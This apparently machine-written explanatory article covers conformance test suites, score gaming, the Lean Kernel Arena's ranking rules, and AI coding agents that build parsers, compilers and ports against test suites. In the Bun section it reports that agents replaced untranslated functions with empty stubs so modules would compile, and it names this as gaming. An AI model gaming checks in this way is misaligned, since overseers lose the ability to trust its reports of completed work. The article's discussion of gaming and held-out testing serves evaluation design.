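# Scoring AI-written software by conformance suites, and how such scores are gamed

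## Specifications, conformance suites and coding agents

A conformance suite is a set of tests that checks whether a program behaves as a specification requires. The specification is a document, such as the standard for a programming language or for web pages. Because the suite is written for the specification rather than for any one program, people can run the same tests on every program built to the standard and compare pass rates, meaning the share of tests on which each program gives the expected outcome. US government offices once relied on such tests when they bought compilers. Today developers also use them to see how much working software an AI system can produce. Programs, the AI systems that write them, or the people who submit either sometimes raise the pass rate without meeting more of the specification.

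### One test from start to finish

An HTML parser is the part of a browser that turns the HTML text of a web page into a tree of nested elements. People who write web pages often leave out closing tags, and the HTML standard has rules for what a parser must do then. Roughly, if a new paragraph starts while an earlier one is still open, the parser must close the earlier one first.

A public suite called html5lib-tests checks such rules. The description of its file format, *Tree Construction Tests*, contains a worked example for this one. The input is `<p>One<p>Two`, which opens two paragraphs and closes neither. The expected outcome is this tree:

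```
| <html>
|   <head>
|   <body>
|     <p>
|       "One"
|     <p>
|       "Two"
```

The harness, the software that runs the tests and records the results, passes the input to the parser unchanged. It prints the parser's tree in the same notation as the expected tree, with one line per node and two more spaces of indentation for each level of nesting, and compares the two texts. A parser without the rule would put the second paragraph inside the first, so its last two lines would be indented further and the test would fail. The file also lists one parse error, because the input lacks a document type declaration. Only the number of errors has to match here, so the wording of the messages can differ between parsers.

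These tests do not depend on how a parser works internally or what language it is written in. Firefox's source code includes a copy of *Tree Construction Tests*, and html5rw's *HTML5 Parser Test Suite* reports that a parser written in OCaml, a much less common language, passed all 8,888 tests it ran from the same suite.

### Where the expected outcome comes from

In software testing, an oracle is whatever supplies the expected outcome. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of 83 studies, divide a test into the input, the program, its output and the oracle, and consider the oracle the hard part. Their running example is a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. If it returns "false" for 1900, it is correct, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. Anyone can look up that rule, but for most real programs nobody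 knows the right answer in advance, and working it out by hand takes a lot of work.

*Perfect is the enemy of test oracle* (2023) describes the three kinds into which the testing literature usually sorts automated oracles. A specified oracle determines the exact expected output and compares the program's output with it. A derived oracle separates correct from incorrect behaviour without knowing the exact output, for example by comparing the outputs of two programs that should agree. An implicit oracle relies only on what is true of nearly any program, such as that it shouldn't crash, so it catches few kinds of bug.

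A conformance suite is supposed to rest on a specification, but somebody has to turn that prose into expected outcomes. Commonly, a person either reads the standard and writes down what follows from it, or runs an existing program and records the output. In the second case, the program becomes the reference implementation, and the suite inherits its bugs. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would point to when defending a verdict. One could defend the paragraph test by pointing to a rule in the HTML standard, but a recorded output only by pointing to another program. They also caution that a defective specification can be a worse guide than a well-checked reference implementation.

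A conformance suite checks programs against a specification, while a project's own unit tests check the parts of one program and may encode whatever that program currently does. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, says in its *web platform tests* guide that every assertion in a test shared by browsers should follow from a binding requirement of a specification and not go beyond it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, keeps the shared suite in one directory and its own tests, which may use Mozilla-only features, in another.

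A project's own tests can also serve as a conformance suite. In *12 posts tagged “conformance-suites”*, the developer Simon Willison describes how Bun, a program for running JavaScript, moved from one programming language to another. Its tests were in a third language, so they could serve as a conformance suite for the new version, with the old Bun in effect as the specification. A performance benchmark is different because it measures how fast a program runs, and a fast parser can still build the wrong tree.

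### Certificates and races

COBOL compilers were the first software to be measured against a standard, according to Baird and Oliver's *Programming Language Standards*, a US Navy paper of the mid-1970s. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a machine can run, and COBOL was the government's standard language. Early compiler writers worked from a description of the language that changed many times a year, and they broke its rules at will, so their compilers were incompatible. In the late 1960s a Navy group under Captain Grace Hopper produced the first working set of test routines. By December 1969 the set had grown to 55 programs, on about 18,000 punched cards, and could test the full standard. A federal regulation then required every compiler entering the government's inventory to be validated, and any deviations to be corrected within twelve months.

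The Federal COBOL Compiler Testing Service's *Validation Summary Report* (1978) on an IBM compiler describes the procedure. Staff compiled and ran each test program, which printed its own list of passes and failures, so the compiler under test had translated the code that graded it. When the compiler could not handle a test, staff removed that test and ran the rest again, then listed the discrepancies module by module. The service called its report "necessarily discretionary and judgmental", limited it to one compiler version on one computer and operating system, and said it was not meant for publicity.

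The General Services Administration's *Certificate of Validation* (1986) for a Cray compiler was valid until November 1987 and also covered any later release within that period. The vendor needed revalidation or a new certificate to stay in good standing and on the government's Certified Compiler List for the following year.

The Department of Defense had a similar scheme for the language Ada. The Ada Validation Facility's *Validation Summary Report* (1986) records a run of a standard suite on another IBM compiler. The stated purpose was to check conformance to the Ada standard. The Ada Joint Program Office (1997) gave the Irvine Compiler Corporation a certificate that names the compiler, the machine it ran on and the machine it produced code for, and that expires after nine months.

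Vendors wanted these papers to win sales. Chuck Guzis (2020), in *State of New Jersey needs COBOL programmers*, recalls the "Navy Audit Tests" as a standard requirement for vendors. NTIS, the government's outlet for technical documents, offered the COBOL suite for $550 or $880, depending on the buyer. A vendor could therefore find and fix its failures before the official run, which was a good thing, but it could also learn which features the tests did not cover.

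With browsers, the pressure came from publicity. The Acid tests were web pages that showed how well a browser followed web standards. The Web Standards Project (2008) launched Acid3 in March of that year, and it gave browsers a score out of 100. CSS3.info reported that Ian Hickson wrote 64 of its tests and that browser vendors and web developers submitted the other 36. The project did not claim that the tests were a representative sample. *Acid Redux* (2008) reprints a passage in which Mike Shaver of Mozilla described Acid3 as "quite explicitly about making browser developers jump".

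They did jump, and Safari and Opera raced to be first to pass. In *Teaching to the test*, David Baron (2008) asked whether a score is more informative from before browser makers knew what was in the test or from after. He preferred before, and compiled scores for browsers from around April 2007, the earliest date at which he could find anyone reporting Acid3 bugs to developers. Firefox got 52 or 53, Opera 46, Safari 39 and Internet Explorer 12. The Safari figure was Hickson's, for a slightly later version, because old versions of Safari were hard to install. Baron worked on Firefox, so his preferred measure happened to favour his own browser, but it is still striking that the browser with the highest early score was not one of the two racing to pass.

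One change from that race shows how closely a program can be tailored to a test. On 26 March 2008 David Hyatt (2008), in *Changeset 31322*, altered WebKit, the engine inside Safari, to switch off font smoothing for any web font named "Ahem", the font that Acid3 loads. Six weeks earlier, in a comment on the bug report *Acid3 positioned generated content overlaps border* (2008), he had argued that Acid3 should not require unsmoothed text. Scores could also change without any change to the browser. *Mythbusting* reports that Firefox 4 went from 97 to 100 because Acid3's authors updated the test.

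Larger suites have since taken over, among them test262 for JavaScript and Web Platform Tests for browsers in general. On a web standards mailing list in 2011, one contributor proposed publishing pass percentages so that browsers would compete for 100%, and Baron answered that the percentages were not a useful metric. Apple now lets a browser on an iPhone in the European Union or Japan use an engine other than WebKit only if it passes 90% of Web Platform Tests and 80% of test262 (*Using alternative browser engines in the European Union*; *Using alternative browser engines in Japan*). Open Web Advocacy objects in *Will Apple ever let browsers and Web Apps compete fairly?* that functionality should be left to competition.

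### What a coding agent gets from a suite

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to write, run and revise code over many steps. Suppose an agent is building an HTML parser, and the parser fails the paragraph test. The harness prints the expected and actual trees, and the difference points to the missing rule. The agent edits the code, runs the suite again and moves to the next failure. No person has to inspect the output, because somebody wrote down the correct tree years ago. The same tests work for a parser written in any programming language.

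Willison finds it "pretty astonishing" how far agents get with good language-independent tests. One of his examples is whenwords, a library for phrases like "3 hours ago". Its designer published it without any code, as a specification, instructions for an agent and a file of tests. Users have their own agent write the library in whatever language they need.

The same loop has a weakness, because a general fix and a special case for one test produce the same line in the harness's output, and that line is often the only feedback the agent gets.

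### What counts as gaming

Gaming means raising the score without making the program follow the specification better. In most cases, a score has been gamed if it would drop on new tests written from the same specification and run in a clean environment.

Hardcoding is writing the expected outcomes of particular tests into the program instead of implementing the general behaviour. For example, a parser might recognise the exact text `<p>One<p>Two` and print a stored tree. A leak is any way an answer or expected outcome reaches the entrant from outside the task as set, such as through a file of solutions left on the same disk. Tampering is changing the harness, or feeding it false information, so that it records a better result than the program should get, such as by editing the script that counts failures.

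Fresh tests expose the hardcoded parser, because `<p>Three<p>Four` isn't in its store. Running the tests in a clean environment, with an untouched harness and no stray files or network access, deals with tampering. Leaks are harder to handle, because if an agent finds a finished, correct parser on the disk and copies it, the copy will pass any fresh test in any environment. The score is then accurate for the program but is no evidence of what the agent can build, so when the score is meant to measure the agent, the agent has to build the program in a clean environment too.

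Developers can work towards known tests without gaming them. Baron saw value in fixing the bugs that Acid3 exposed, and thought it unlikely that his team would implement only the subset of a standard needed to pass. A feature built properly in response to a known test also passes fresh ones. The Ahem change would fail a test that used another font with the same shapes, but if Hyatt was right that no specification called for the result, such a test shouldn't exist. Checking a program against fresh tests only works where the tests follow from the specification. It also doesn't measure intent, so a program that fits the known tests too closely by accident loses points just as a rigged one does.

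Few people have the resources to write a fresh suite each time they want to check a score, so they usually divide the tests into a visible set and a held-out set, both drawn from the same specification. The entrant can read or run the visible tests while building the program but does not see the held-out tests before scoring. The held-out gap is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 80% of the held-out tests has a gap of 15 percentage points.

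## How a contest turns test results into a ranking

A pass rate gives every failed test the same weight. That works badly when one kind of mistake is much worse than another, as with programs that check mathematical proofs. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public contest for such programs, ranks them by its own rule. It publishes every entrant's result on every test, so anyone can recompute the table under a different rule and see which programs change position. Unless another date is given, the figures here are from the table of 28 November 2026.

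### What a proof checker does

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs so that a computer can check them. They rarely write out every step, so Lean's front end fills in the gaps and produces a complete formal proof. A much smaller program, the kernel, then accepts or rejects it. The kernel treats a theorem as a type and a proof as an expression that must have that type, so it checks proofs much as a compiler rejects a program that adds a number to text. A bug in the front end may produce a broken proof, but a correct kernel will reject it.

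People who don't want to rely on a single kernel can run the same proof through a second one. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official one. The new checker could check all of mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics in Lean, and ran 20% to 50% slower than the official one. Joachim Breitner opened the Arena to checkers like this in January 2026. The Arena had five entries in February and 36 by late November, counting two versions of the official kernel. Some, such as the checkers written in COBOL, Fortran and TeX (a typesetting language), are clearly for fun.

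An entrant receives a text file containing an exported proof and the definitions it depends on. The format is so verbose that one participant in the contest's discussion thread counted 572 lines for a one-line theorem about addition. The entrant must answer accept, reject or decline.

### Three groups of tests

The checker must reject an invalid proof in 97 tests and accept a valid one in another 150. A further 30 tests have no expected outcome and don't count towards correctness.

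In Lean, `False` is a statement that has no proof, and `True` is one with a trivial proof. One of the 97 tests, proj-of-prop, defines a wrapper for proofs of `False`, puts the trivial proof of `True` into it, and takes it out as a proof of `False`. A checker that reads the wrapper's type without checking what went in will accept this. Everything follows from `False`, so anyone could use the same trick to get any theorem past that checker.

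The valid proofs range from definitions a few lines long to the whole of mathlib. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, the exported library is 5.9 GB and has 112.1 million lines. Checkers have 68.7 minutes to check it, about twice as long as the official kernel needs.

The 30 tests without an expected outcome come from a gap in the specification. On the Arena's first day, somebody asked why nanoda, a checker by Chris Bailey, had a test marked wrong for accepting a "theorem" whose statement wasn't a proposition. Breitner (2026), in *Lean Kernel Arena*, agreed that the case was borderline, since nobody can prove `False` that way. But he had little guidance besides the official kernel, which makes the check, so he preferred that other checkers make it too. Bailey added it within half an hour. A month later, Breitner was still asking whether the specification was simply whatever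 the official kernel does, including in odd corner cases, and suggested possibly counting doubtful tests separately. The group of 30 now serves roughly that purpose. The official kernel runs out of time on two of them.

Checkers may also decline a test. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online guide for people who write checkers, says developers can choose to support only part of the language, for example by omitting the rules for defining new inductive types. Breitner's own small checker does this. He said it should be sound on the part it covers but probably wasn't, and he offered a drink to anyone who found a soundness bug.

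The Arena also counts crashes and timeouts as declined. The TeX checker, overfull, has 67 declined tests among the 247 that count, and all 67 are timeouts. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* warns that its integration with the harness reports both rejected proofs and other failures as "rejected", so a failure on an invalid proof could earn credit as a correct rejection.

### The ranking order

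The Arena sorts its entrants by four criteria:

1. the number of invalid proofs they wrongly accept;
2. the number of valid proofs they wrongly reject;
3. the time they take on mathlib, with those that don't manage it below those that do;
4. the number of tests they decline.

Each later criterion is used only to rank entrants that tie on all the earlier ones. This is called lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words the same way, letter by letter. For example, nanoclo and vow-lean-kernel each accept two invalid proofs and reject one valid proof, so they tie on the first two criteria. Nanoclo ranks higher because it checks mathlib in 8.37 minutes, while vow-lean-kernel doesn't finish.

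For the time criterion, the Arena counts the instructions a checker executes and converts them to seconds at a fixed rate of 6 billion per second, rather than measuring elapsed time. An entrant therefore gains nothing by spreading its work over several processor cores.

The TeX checker overfull ranks 25th, one place above Carneiro's lean4lean, because overfull has no wrong answers and lean4lean has seven. It ranks higher even though its pass rate is much lower. Carneiro's checker gives the right answer on all 97 invalid proofs and 143 of the 150 valid ones, and declines none, so its pass rate is 240 out of 247, or 97.2%. The TeX checker is right on 80 of the invalid proofs and 100 of the valid ones, for a pass rate of 72.9%.

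There is a decent case for this with proof checkers. If a checker wrongly accepts a proof, its user believes something unproved and has no reason to look again. A wrong rejection does less damage, but it sends someone looking for an error that isn't there. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* shows that two of its seven were large developments rather than small artificial tests. A declined test misleads nobody, and the user can try another checker. When several checkers are available, one that declines hard proofs but is never wrong is a useful second opinion.

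The case for the ranking is weaker when choosing which checker to install. Lean4lean checks mathlib in 40.3 minutes, while overfull times out on all nine large exports, including the smallest, which the official kernel checks in 0.38 seconds. The ranking measures how far users can trust a checker's answer and gives little weight to how often they get one.

For example, the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "always-decline"*, in a copy from June 2026, describes a program that immediately declines every input. The organisers used it to test the harness. The program isn't in the November table, but the stated rules would have ranked it 26th, just above lean4lean.

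For some other software, the same order would reward the wrong behavior. In a contest of HTML parsers under the Arena's rules, a developer unsure how to handle missing closing tags would do best to have the parser decline every page that lacked one, and a browser with that parser would be of little use on the web. Compilers fall somewhere in between, because stopping with an error message does less harm than silently producing wrong machine code, but nobody wants a compiler that refuses most programs.

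### Four scoring rules compared

Suppose a suite has *N* tests, and an entrant gets *c* right, wrongly accepts *a*, wrongly rejects *r* and declines *d*, so that *c + a + r + d = N*. Four ways of scoring it are:

- plain pass rate: *c / N*;
- weighted rate: (*c − w·r − v·a*) */ N*, where *w* and *v* are the penalties for a wrong rejection and a wrong acceptance;
- all-or-nothing: the entrant succeeds if *c = N* and otherwise fails;
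- lexicographic: compare *a* first, then *r*, and so on.

The table below applies them to six entrants and three trivial programs. The weighted column uses *w* = 10 and *v* = 20, chosen only for illustration, and leaves out the division by *N*. Each trivial program is listed with the place it would take if it were added to the November table.

| Entrant | Right | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Declined | Plain pass rate | Weighted points | Arena place |
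|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | 247 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 247 | 1 |
| overfull | 180 | 0 | 0 | 67 | 72.9% | 180 | 25 |
| lean4lean | 240 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 97.2% | 170 | 26 |
| tenet-jvm | 245 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 99.2% | 215 | 28 |
| vow-lean-kernel | 200 | 2 | 1 | 44 | 81.0% | 150 | 30 |
| rpylean | 241 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 97.6% | 161 | 33 |
| always accept | 150 | 97 | 0 | 0 | 60.7% | −1,790 | 37 |
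| always reject | 97 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 39.3% | −1,403 | 28 |
| always decline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 247 | 0% | 0 | 26 |

A program that accepts everything without reading it gets a plain pass rate of 60.7% only because 150 of the 247 tests are valid proofs. Averaging the pass rates on valid and invalid proofs would give 50% both to this program and to one that rejects everything, which would make it obvious that neither checks the proofs.

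The plain rate also counts a declined test the same as a wrong answer, so a developer can raise a program's score by making it guess instead of decline. Suppose overfull's developer changed it to accept any proof it couldn't finish in time. It would correctly accept the 50 valid proofs on which it now times out, and its pass rate would rise from 72.9% to 93.1%. But it would also accept 17 invalid proofs, which would make it worthless as a checker.

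Large enough penalties for wrong acceptances remove the incentive to guess. Suppose a correct acceptance scores 1 point, a wrong one loses *v* points, and declining scores zero. If a checker's acceptances are right with probability *p* on some kind of proof, accepting scores *p − v*(1 − *p*) points on average, which beats declining only when *p* is above *v*/(1 + *v*). With *v* = 20, that threshold is about 95%. Without a penalty it is zero, so guessing always raises the average score.

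But the choice of weights can decide the result. Overfull beats lean4lean only when the penalty for a wrong rejection is more than about 8.6 points (60 divided by 7). Changing the penalty from 10 to 8 would therefore reverse their order, and there is no obvious reason to prefer 10.

A lexicographic order avoids arguments over how to weight the two kinds of mistake by giving one of them an extreme weight. Ranking entrants by 151*a + r*, smallest first, gives the same order as the Arena's first two criteria, because *r* can't exceed 150. One wrong acceptance thus outweighs any possible number of wrong rejections. In the table, a program that rejects everything would take 28th place, ahead of tenet-jvm, which makes two mistakes in 247 tests and checks all of mathlib. I doubt anybody would defend that comparison. It is tolerable in the Arena because the entrants are trying to write working checkers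 and everyone can read the counts, but it would not be in a contest with prize money.

The first criterion also relies on every wrongly accepted proof being serious. The non-propositional theorem from the first day is still one of the tests that checkers must reject, and accepting it carries the same penalty as accepting a proof of `False`.

All-or-nothing scoring needs no weights. Eleven of the 36 entrants get all 247 tests right, and the other 25 tie, so tenet-jvm scores no better than a program that accepts everything. The rule also gets harsher as the suite grows. A program with a 99% chance of passing each of 247 independent tests would pass all of them only about 8% of the time. Real tests aren't independent, so this figure exaggerates the effect, but a single faulty test would still fail every correct program.

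Correctness makes more sense as an entry condition than as a score. Paradigm runs a contest to make one program finish in as few processor cycles as possible. Its judge first rejects any program with incorrect output, however fast, then repeats the run on nine random seeds and takes the highest cycle count as the score.

Ranking by a plain count of solved problems is sometimes fine. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* gives AI systems hard theorems to prove and ranks the systems by how many they solve. Software verifies each proof before it counts, so a wrong proof never reaches anyone who might rely on it. Failing to solve a problem therefore has the same effect as declining it, and there is little reason to score the two differently.

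### How similar tests inflate a rate

Of the 247 scored tests, 141 belong to a tutorial that Breitner wrote for people who want to build a checker and don't know where to start. They work through the tests in order, extending their program until each one passes. This is a good way to learn, but it means that more than half of the scored tests barely separate the entrants. Twenty-five of the 36 entrants pass all 141, and only one passes fewer than 135.

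Some of these tests are near-duplicates. Five have the same description, "Some level computation", and concern the levels into which Lean sorts its types. One entrant, canonical-min, wrongly rejects all five, and the other 35 accept all five. Four of the five tests therefore don't help tell these entrants apart, but they still count in the rate.

If a program passes *c* of *N* tests and someone adds *k* close variants of a test it already passes, its rate rises from *c/N* to (*c + k*)/(*N + k*). The tutorial tests have nearly this effect on overfull, which passes 140 of those 141 tests but only 40 of the 106 others. They raise its rate from 37.7% to 72.9%. If the tutorial and the rest each counted for half, its rate would still be 68.5%, so an easy group would still have a lot of influence.

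Duplicates can lower a score just as easily. Three of lean4lean's seven wrong rejections came after nearly the same running time (775 to 782 milliseconds) and may well have one cause. Lexicographic ranking has the same problem with its first criterion. Nanoclo's two wrong acceptances are on the test rec-rule-proof-irrel and its "nested" version, so one bug could be counted twice. Only all-or-nothing scoring avoids this, because one failure has the same effect as several.

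### An entrant that an AI agent wrote

The Arena's main table lists each checker's programming language but not how its developers wrote it, so readers can't tell from it how many checkers AI wrote. AI wrote at least one of them. Paulo Matos designed a programming language called Vow for coding agents to use, and challenged an agent to write a complete Lean kernel in it. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes the work as "100% agentic", done with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

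The result is a working checker, but not yet a good one. It correctly rejects 84 invalid proofs, wrongly accepts two and declines 11. It accepts 116 valid proofs, wrongly rejects one and declines 33. These results put it in 30th place. It passes every tutorial test but only 59 of the other 106, or 55.7%, which shows that a perfect tutorial score is a poor guide to performance on the rest. The difference isn't a held-out gap, because all the tests are public and the other 106 are harder.

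The Arena's results contradict one claim in the entry's description and leave another unconfirmed. According to the description, the checker is "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but it accepted two invalid proofs in the Arena. The description also states that the checker accepts all of Init, the core of Lean's standard library, but the checker ran out of time on Init in the Arena. It may accept Init with a longer time limit. On the much smaller file that Init starts from, it took 49 times as long as the official kernel.

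AI has also contributed to the tests. One test that checkers must reject is a proof of `False` that exploits a mistake in handling type levels. It is credited to Anthony Wang using Aristotle, an AI system for proving theorems in Lean.

### Why results compare only within a round

The Lean Kernel Arena divides its results into rounds. While a round is open, the organisers rebuild the table whenever a checker or a test changes. When they close it, they archive the results along with the tests. The Arena's *Rounds* explains that they do this because checkers, tests and the version of Lean all change between rounds, and timings depend on the machine. As of 29 August 2026, the organisers had not closed a round.

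New tests can change a score a great deal even when the program stays the same. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, from 17 June, lists 102 proofs to accept and 49 to reject. A program that always accepts would have passed 67.5% of these tests, compared with 60.7% of the 247 tests in November. Sonanoda got 149 of the 151 right, but this doesn't show how it would do on the 247.

Expected outcomes also change. In June, checkers had to reject two tests named etaRuleK and etaCtor. In November, tests named eta-rule-k and eta-ctor are among the 30 without an expected outcome. Nano-lean, which ranks first, accepts both. If they are the same tests, as their names suggest, nano-lean would have had two wrong acceptances under the June rules and ranked below lean4lean.

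A checker can lose points even when neither it nor the list of tests changes. Lean4lean verifies that certain basic definitions are exactly what it expects, so it depends on the version of Lean that produced the export. In February Breitner moved some tests to a newer version. This brought in a fix that let nanoda pass, but lean4lean began to fail on those tests. He expected it to pass again once its developers had updated it for the new release.

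## Software that AI agents have written against a suite

An agent may be able to use a conformance suite while it writes a program, or it may be tested on the suite only afterwards. In four well-known projects of 2025 and 2026, agents could run the tests as often as they liked while they worked, and two of the projects reported a pass rate of 100%. Agents did much worse on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks published in May 2026, in which somebody else runs the tests on the finished program and the agent has seen few or none of them. None of the nine models tested completed a single task.

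### Four projects with the tests open

These are the builders' own figures:

| Project | Starting point | Tests | Reported result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustHTML | another parser's Rust code (final version) | html5lib-tests | 100% of 8,500+ tests | a couple of months, off-hours | not given |
| Ladybird's JavaScript front end | its own C++ code | test262 and Ladybird's own tests | no regressions in 65,359 tests | two weeks | not given |
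| Bun | its own Zig code | Bun's own suite | 100% | 11 days | about $165,000 |
| Anthropic's C compiler | a description of the goal | GCC's "torture tests" and other suites | 99% on most suites | two weeks | just under $20,000 |

JustHTML, an HTML parser in Python, was written twice with a coding agent, and each version went from passing less than 1% of html5lib-tests to passing all of them. In *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents*, Stenström (2025) describes asking an agent for a basic parser, working with it to reach about 30%, then reorganising the code and eventually passing every test. But the parser was slow, and while looking for ways to speed it up he found html5ever, a fast and very correct parser in Rust. He discarded his version and started again, this time telling the agent to consult html5ever's code. The released parser is therefore a port of html5ever's logic, although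 the discarded one reached 100% without that code to hand.

Stenström wrote none of the code himself. He chose the structure, reviewed changes as they went in and rejected bad decisions, and he says he still doesn't know HTML5 properly. He reasoned that the tests covered everything important, so any line that no test exercised could be deleted. This shrank the parser's tree-building code from 786 lines to 453. He then worried that he had cut too much, and had the agent write a fuzzer, a program that generates broken web pages at random. Some of these pages made the parser fail, even though it had passed the whole suite. After repairs, it handled 3 million of them without crashing.

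JustHTML soon became a starting point for ports to other languages. *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2* (Willison, 2025) describes a version that took 4.5 hours and little more than two prompts, and passes 9,200 of the tests. Willison (2025) reports in *swift-justhtml* that an OCaml parser and a Swift one followed. The models had improved since Stenström began, but Willison's agent also had a finished parser to translate, and these projects don't show how much each helped.

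Ladybird is a new browser with its own JavaScript engine. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes translating the engine's front end from C++ to Rust. The front end reads JavaScript and turns it into simple instructions called bytecode. Kling decided what to port and in what order, and steered two coding agents with hundreds of small prompts. He estimates that the same work would have taken him several months by hand.

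Kling's "zero regressions" on test262 means only that the Rust version did no worse than the C++ version, so tests that the C++ version failed may still fail. But Kling also required the two versions to produce identical bytecode, which is a much stricter check. Any piece of JavaScript can then serve as a test, because the C++ version supplies the expected result. Kling browsed the web with both versions running side by side and reports identical output for all the JavaScript they ran. The drawback is that a faithful copy keeps the old version's bugs. By the end of February, Ladybird (2026) had enabled the Rust version by default on all platforms.

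Bun, a program for running JavaScript, was by far the largest port, and its own tests served as the conformance suite. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines of Zig and that the suite had more than 60,000 tests on Linux, with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner discloses that he used a pre-release Anthropic model, so this is a company's account of its own product.

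At the busiest times, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Sumner first spent three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. He then set up loops in which one copy wrote code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. He watched these loops for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when something went wrong. When he asked for every module to compile, the agents put empty stubs in place of functions that didn't compile. The modules then compiled, but those functions hadn't been translated, which is gaming on a small scale. He told the reviewing copies to reject such workarounds. Before merging the result, he checked by hand that the harness was running the tests and not skipping them.

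The port passed the suite on every platform but still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One arose because Bun's Zig code performed a necessary update inside an assertion, a check that programmers add to catch their own mistakes. Zig runs that code in every build, but the Rust macro that replaced the assertion drops it from release builds. Without the update, reloading pages during development broke for some projects. Another regression came from a placeholder of 64 where the original had 2,048. It cut the number of long file names that Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded the new limit.

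Claude Code has run on the Rust port of Bun since 17 June, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed. A month later, Bun had still not released the port outside its testing channel (Willison, 2026).

Anthropic's C compiler was written from scratch. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini asked 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler in Rust that could build the Linux kernel. They had no internet access and could use only Rust's standard library. The resulting 100,000-line compiler builds Linux for three processor families, and also builds SQLite, Redis and the game Doom.

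Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the harness. He looked for good compiler suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests for them, and cut the harness's output to a few lines so it wouldn't fill the model's limited working memory. Left alone, Claude would run tests for hours, so he added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them. The kernel was harder because it is in effect one enormous test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini then compiled most of the kernel with GCC, the standard free compiler, and only some of the files with the new one. If the kernel failed, the fault was in those files, so each agent could look for a different bug.

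The compiler has many known failures. It can't produce code compact enough for the first stage of starting Linux on an x86 processor (its output is over 60 kilobytes, and the limit is 32), so it calls GCC for that step. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, are still buggy. GCC produces more efficient code even with all its optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix some of these problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. Chris Lattner, known for the compiler projects LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*.

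### How much a pass rate says when the builder had the tests

If an agent can rerun the tests until they all pass, a score of 100% mostly shows persistence. The time, money and human help it took are more informative. Even those figures come from a skewed sample, because people seldom write about agents that got stuck at 60%. The four projects show that agents can do this kind of work, but not how often they succeed.

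All four builders also looked outside the suite for faults, by fuzzing, browsing, putting the program into use or trying it on large projects. Those checks are better evidence of the software's quality than the last few percent of the pass rate, because nobody had spent weeks adjusting the program to pass them.

### Benchmarks that use the tests as an exam

*SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) sets agents 22 tasks, ranging from a CSV reader to a JavaScript interpreter. For each task, the agent receives the official standard, a task description, a fixed list of functions the program must provide, and 10% of the tests. It must write the program in MoonBit, a young programming language with few existing libraries. When the agent submits the program, the evaluator runs the hidden tests and reports pass or fail. The agent can then revise the program and resubmit it, with no limit on time or money.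 A task counts as completed only if the program passes every hidden test.

In the February 2026 results, OpenAI's gpt-5.3-codex completed 19 of the 22 tasks and its predecessor, gpt-5.2-codex, completed 17. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 15 and Opus 4.5 completed 10. All four models passed every test in the six easiest tasks.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent much less to work with. It uses 200 open-source programs, ranging from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. The agent receives the compiled program, which it can run but not read, and the user documentation. It has no source code, tests or internet access, and must write a program in any language that behaves the same way. The original program is in effect the specification, and the agent has to find out what it requires by trying inputs.

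Another agent wrote the tests by running each original program on many inputs and recording the program's behavior. There are 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task. Yang and colleagues threw out any test that the original program didn't pass consistently, and any that a dummy program passed. They count a task as completed only if all of its tests pass and nothing suggests that the agent being scored cheated.

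By that standard, all nine models scored zero. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on six programs, or 3% of the tasks. Six of the nine models didn't reach 95% on any task. All nine did better on small tools than on large systems such as FFmpeg or the PHP interpreter, and tasks that were hard for one model were mostly hard for the others.

*RepoMod-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for ports like Bun's, with 21 translations of whole projects across eight programming languages. It rewrites each project's tests to use only the project's public interface, either the command line or a web interface. The original project serves as the reference implementation and must pass all of the rewritten tests.

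Stronger models have come out since these results, so the scores are best read as a lower limit on what agents can do now. In October 2026, for example, Willison wrote about work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

### Three scores for the same runs

On SWE-AGI's six easiest tasks, the model kimi-k2.5 had an average test pass rate of 92.0% but completed only two tasks. That average counts each task equally. Across the six tasks combined, the model passed 1,338 of 1,604 tests, or 83.4%.

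The two rates differ because 1,000 of the 1,604 tests belong to one task, a reader for the files in which the version-control system Git stores its data. Zhang and colleagues don't list kimi-k2.5's results by task, but its two rates are compatible only if roughly 230 to 245 of its 266 failures were in the Git task. The other two or three dozen failures kept it from completing three more tasks. The gap is even larger for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which averaged 76.1% per task but passed 34.7% of all the tests. It completed no task and must have failed nearly every Git test.

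On the eight hardest tasks, the choice of score decides who wins:

| Model | Tasks completed | Average of eight pass rates | All tests together |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.3-codex | 5 | 87.9% | 89.4% |
| gpt-5.2-codex | 4 | 91.2% | 84.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 81.1% | 93.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 67.0% | 67.9% |

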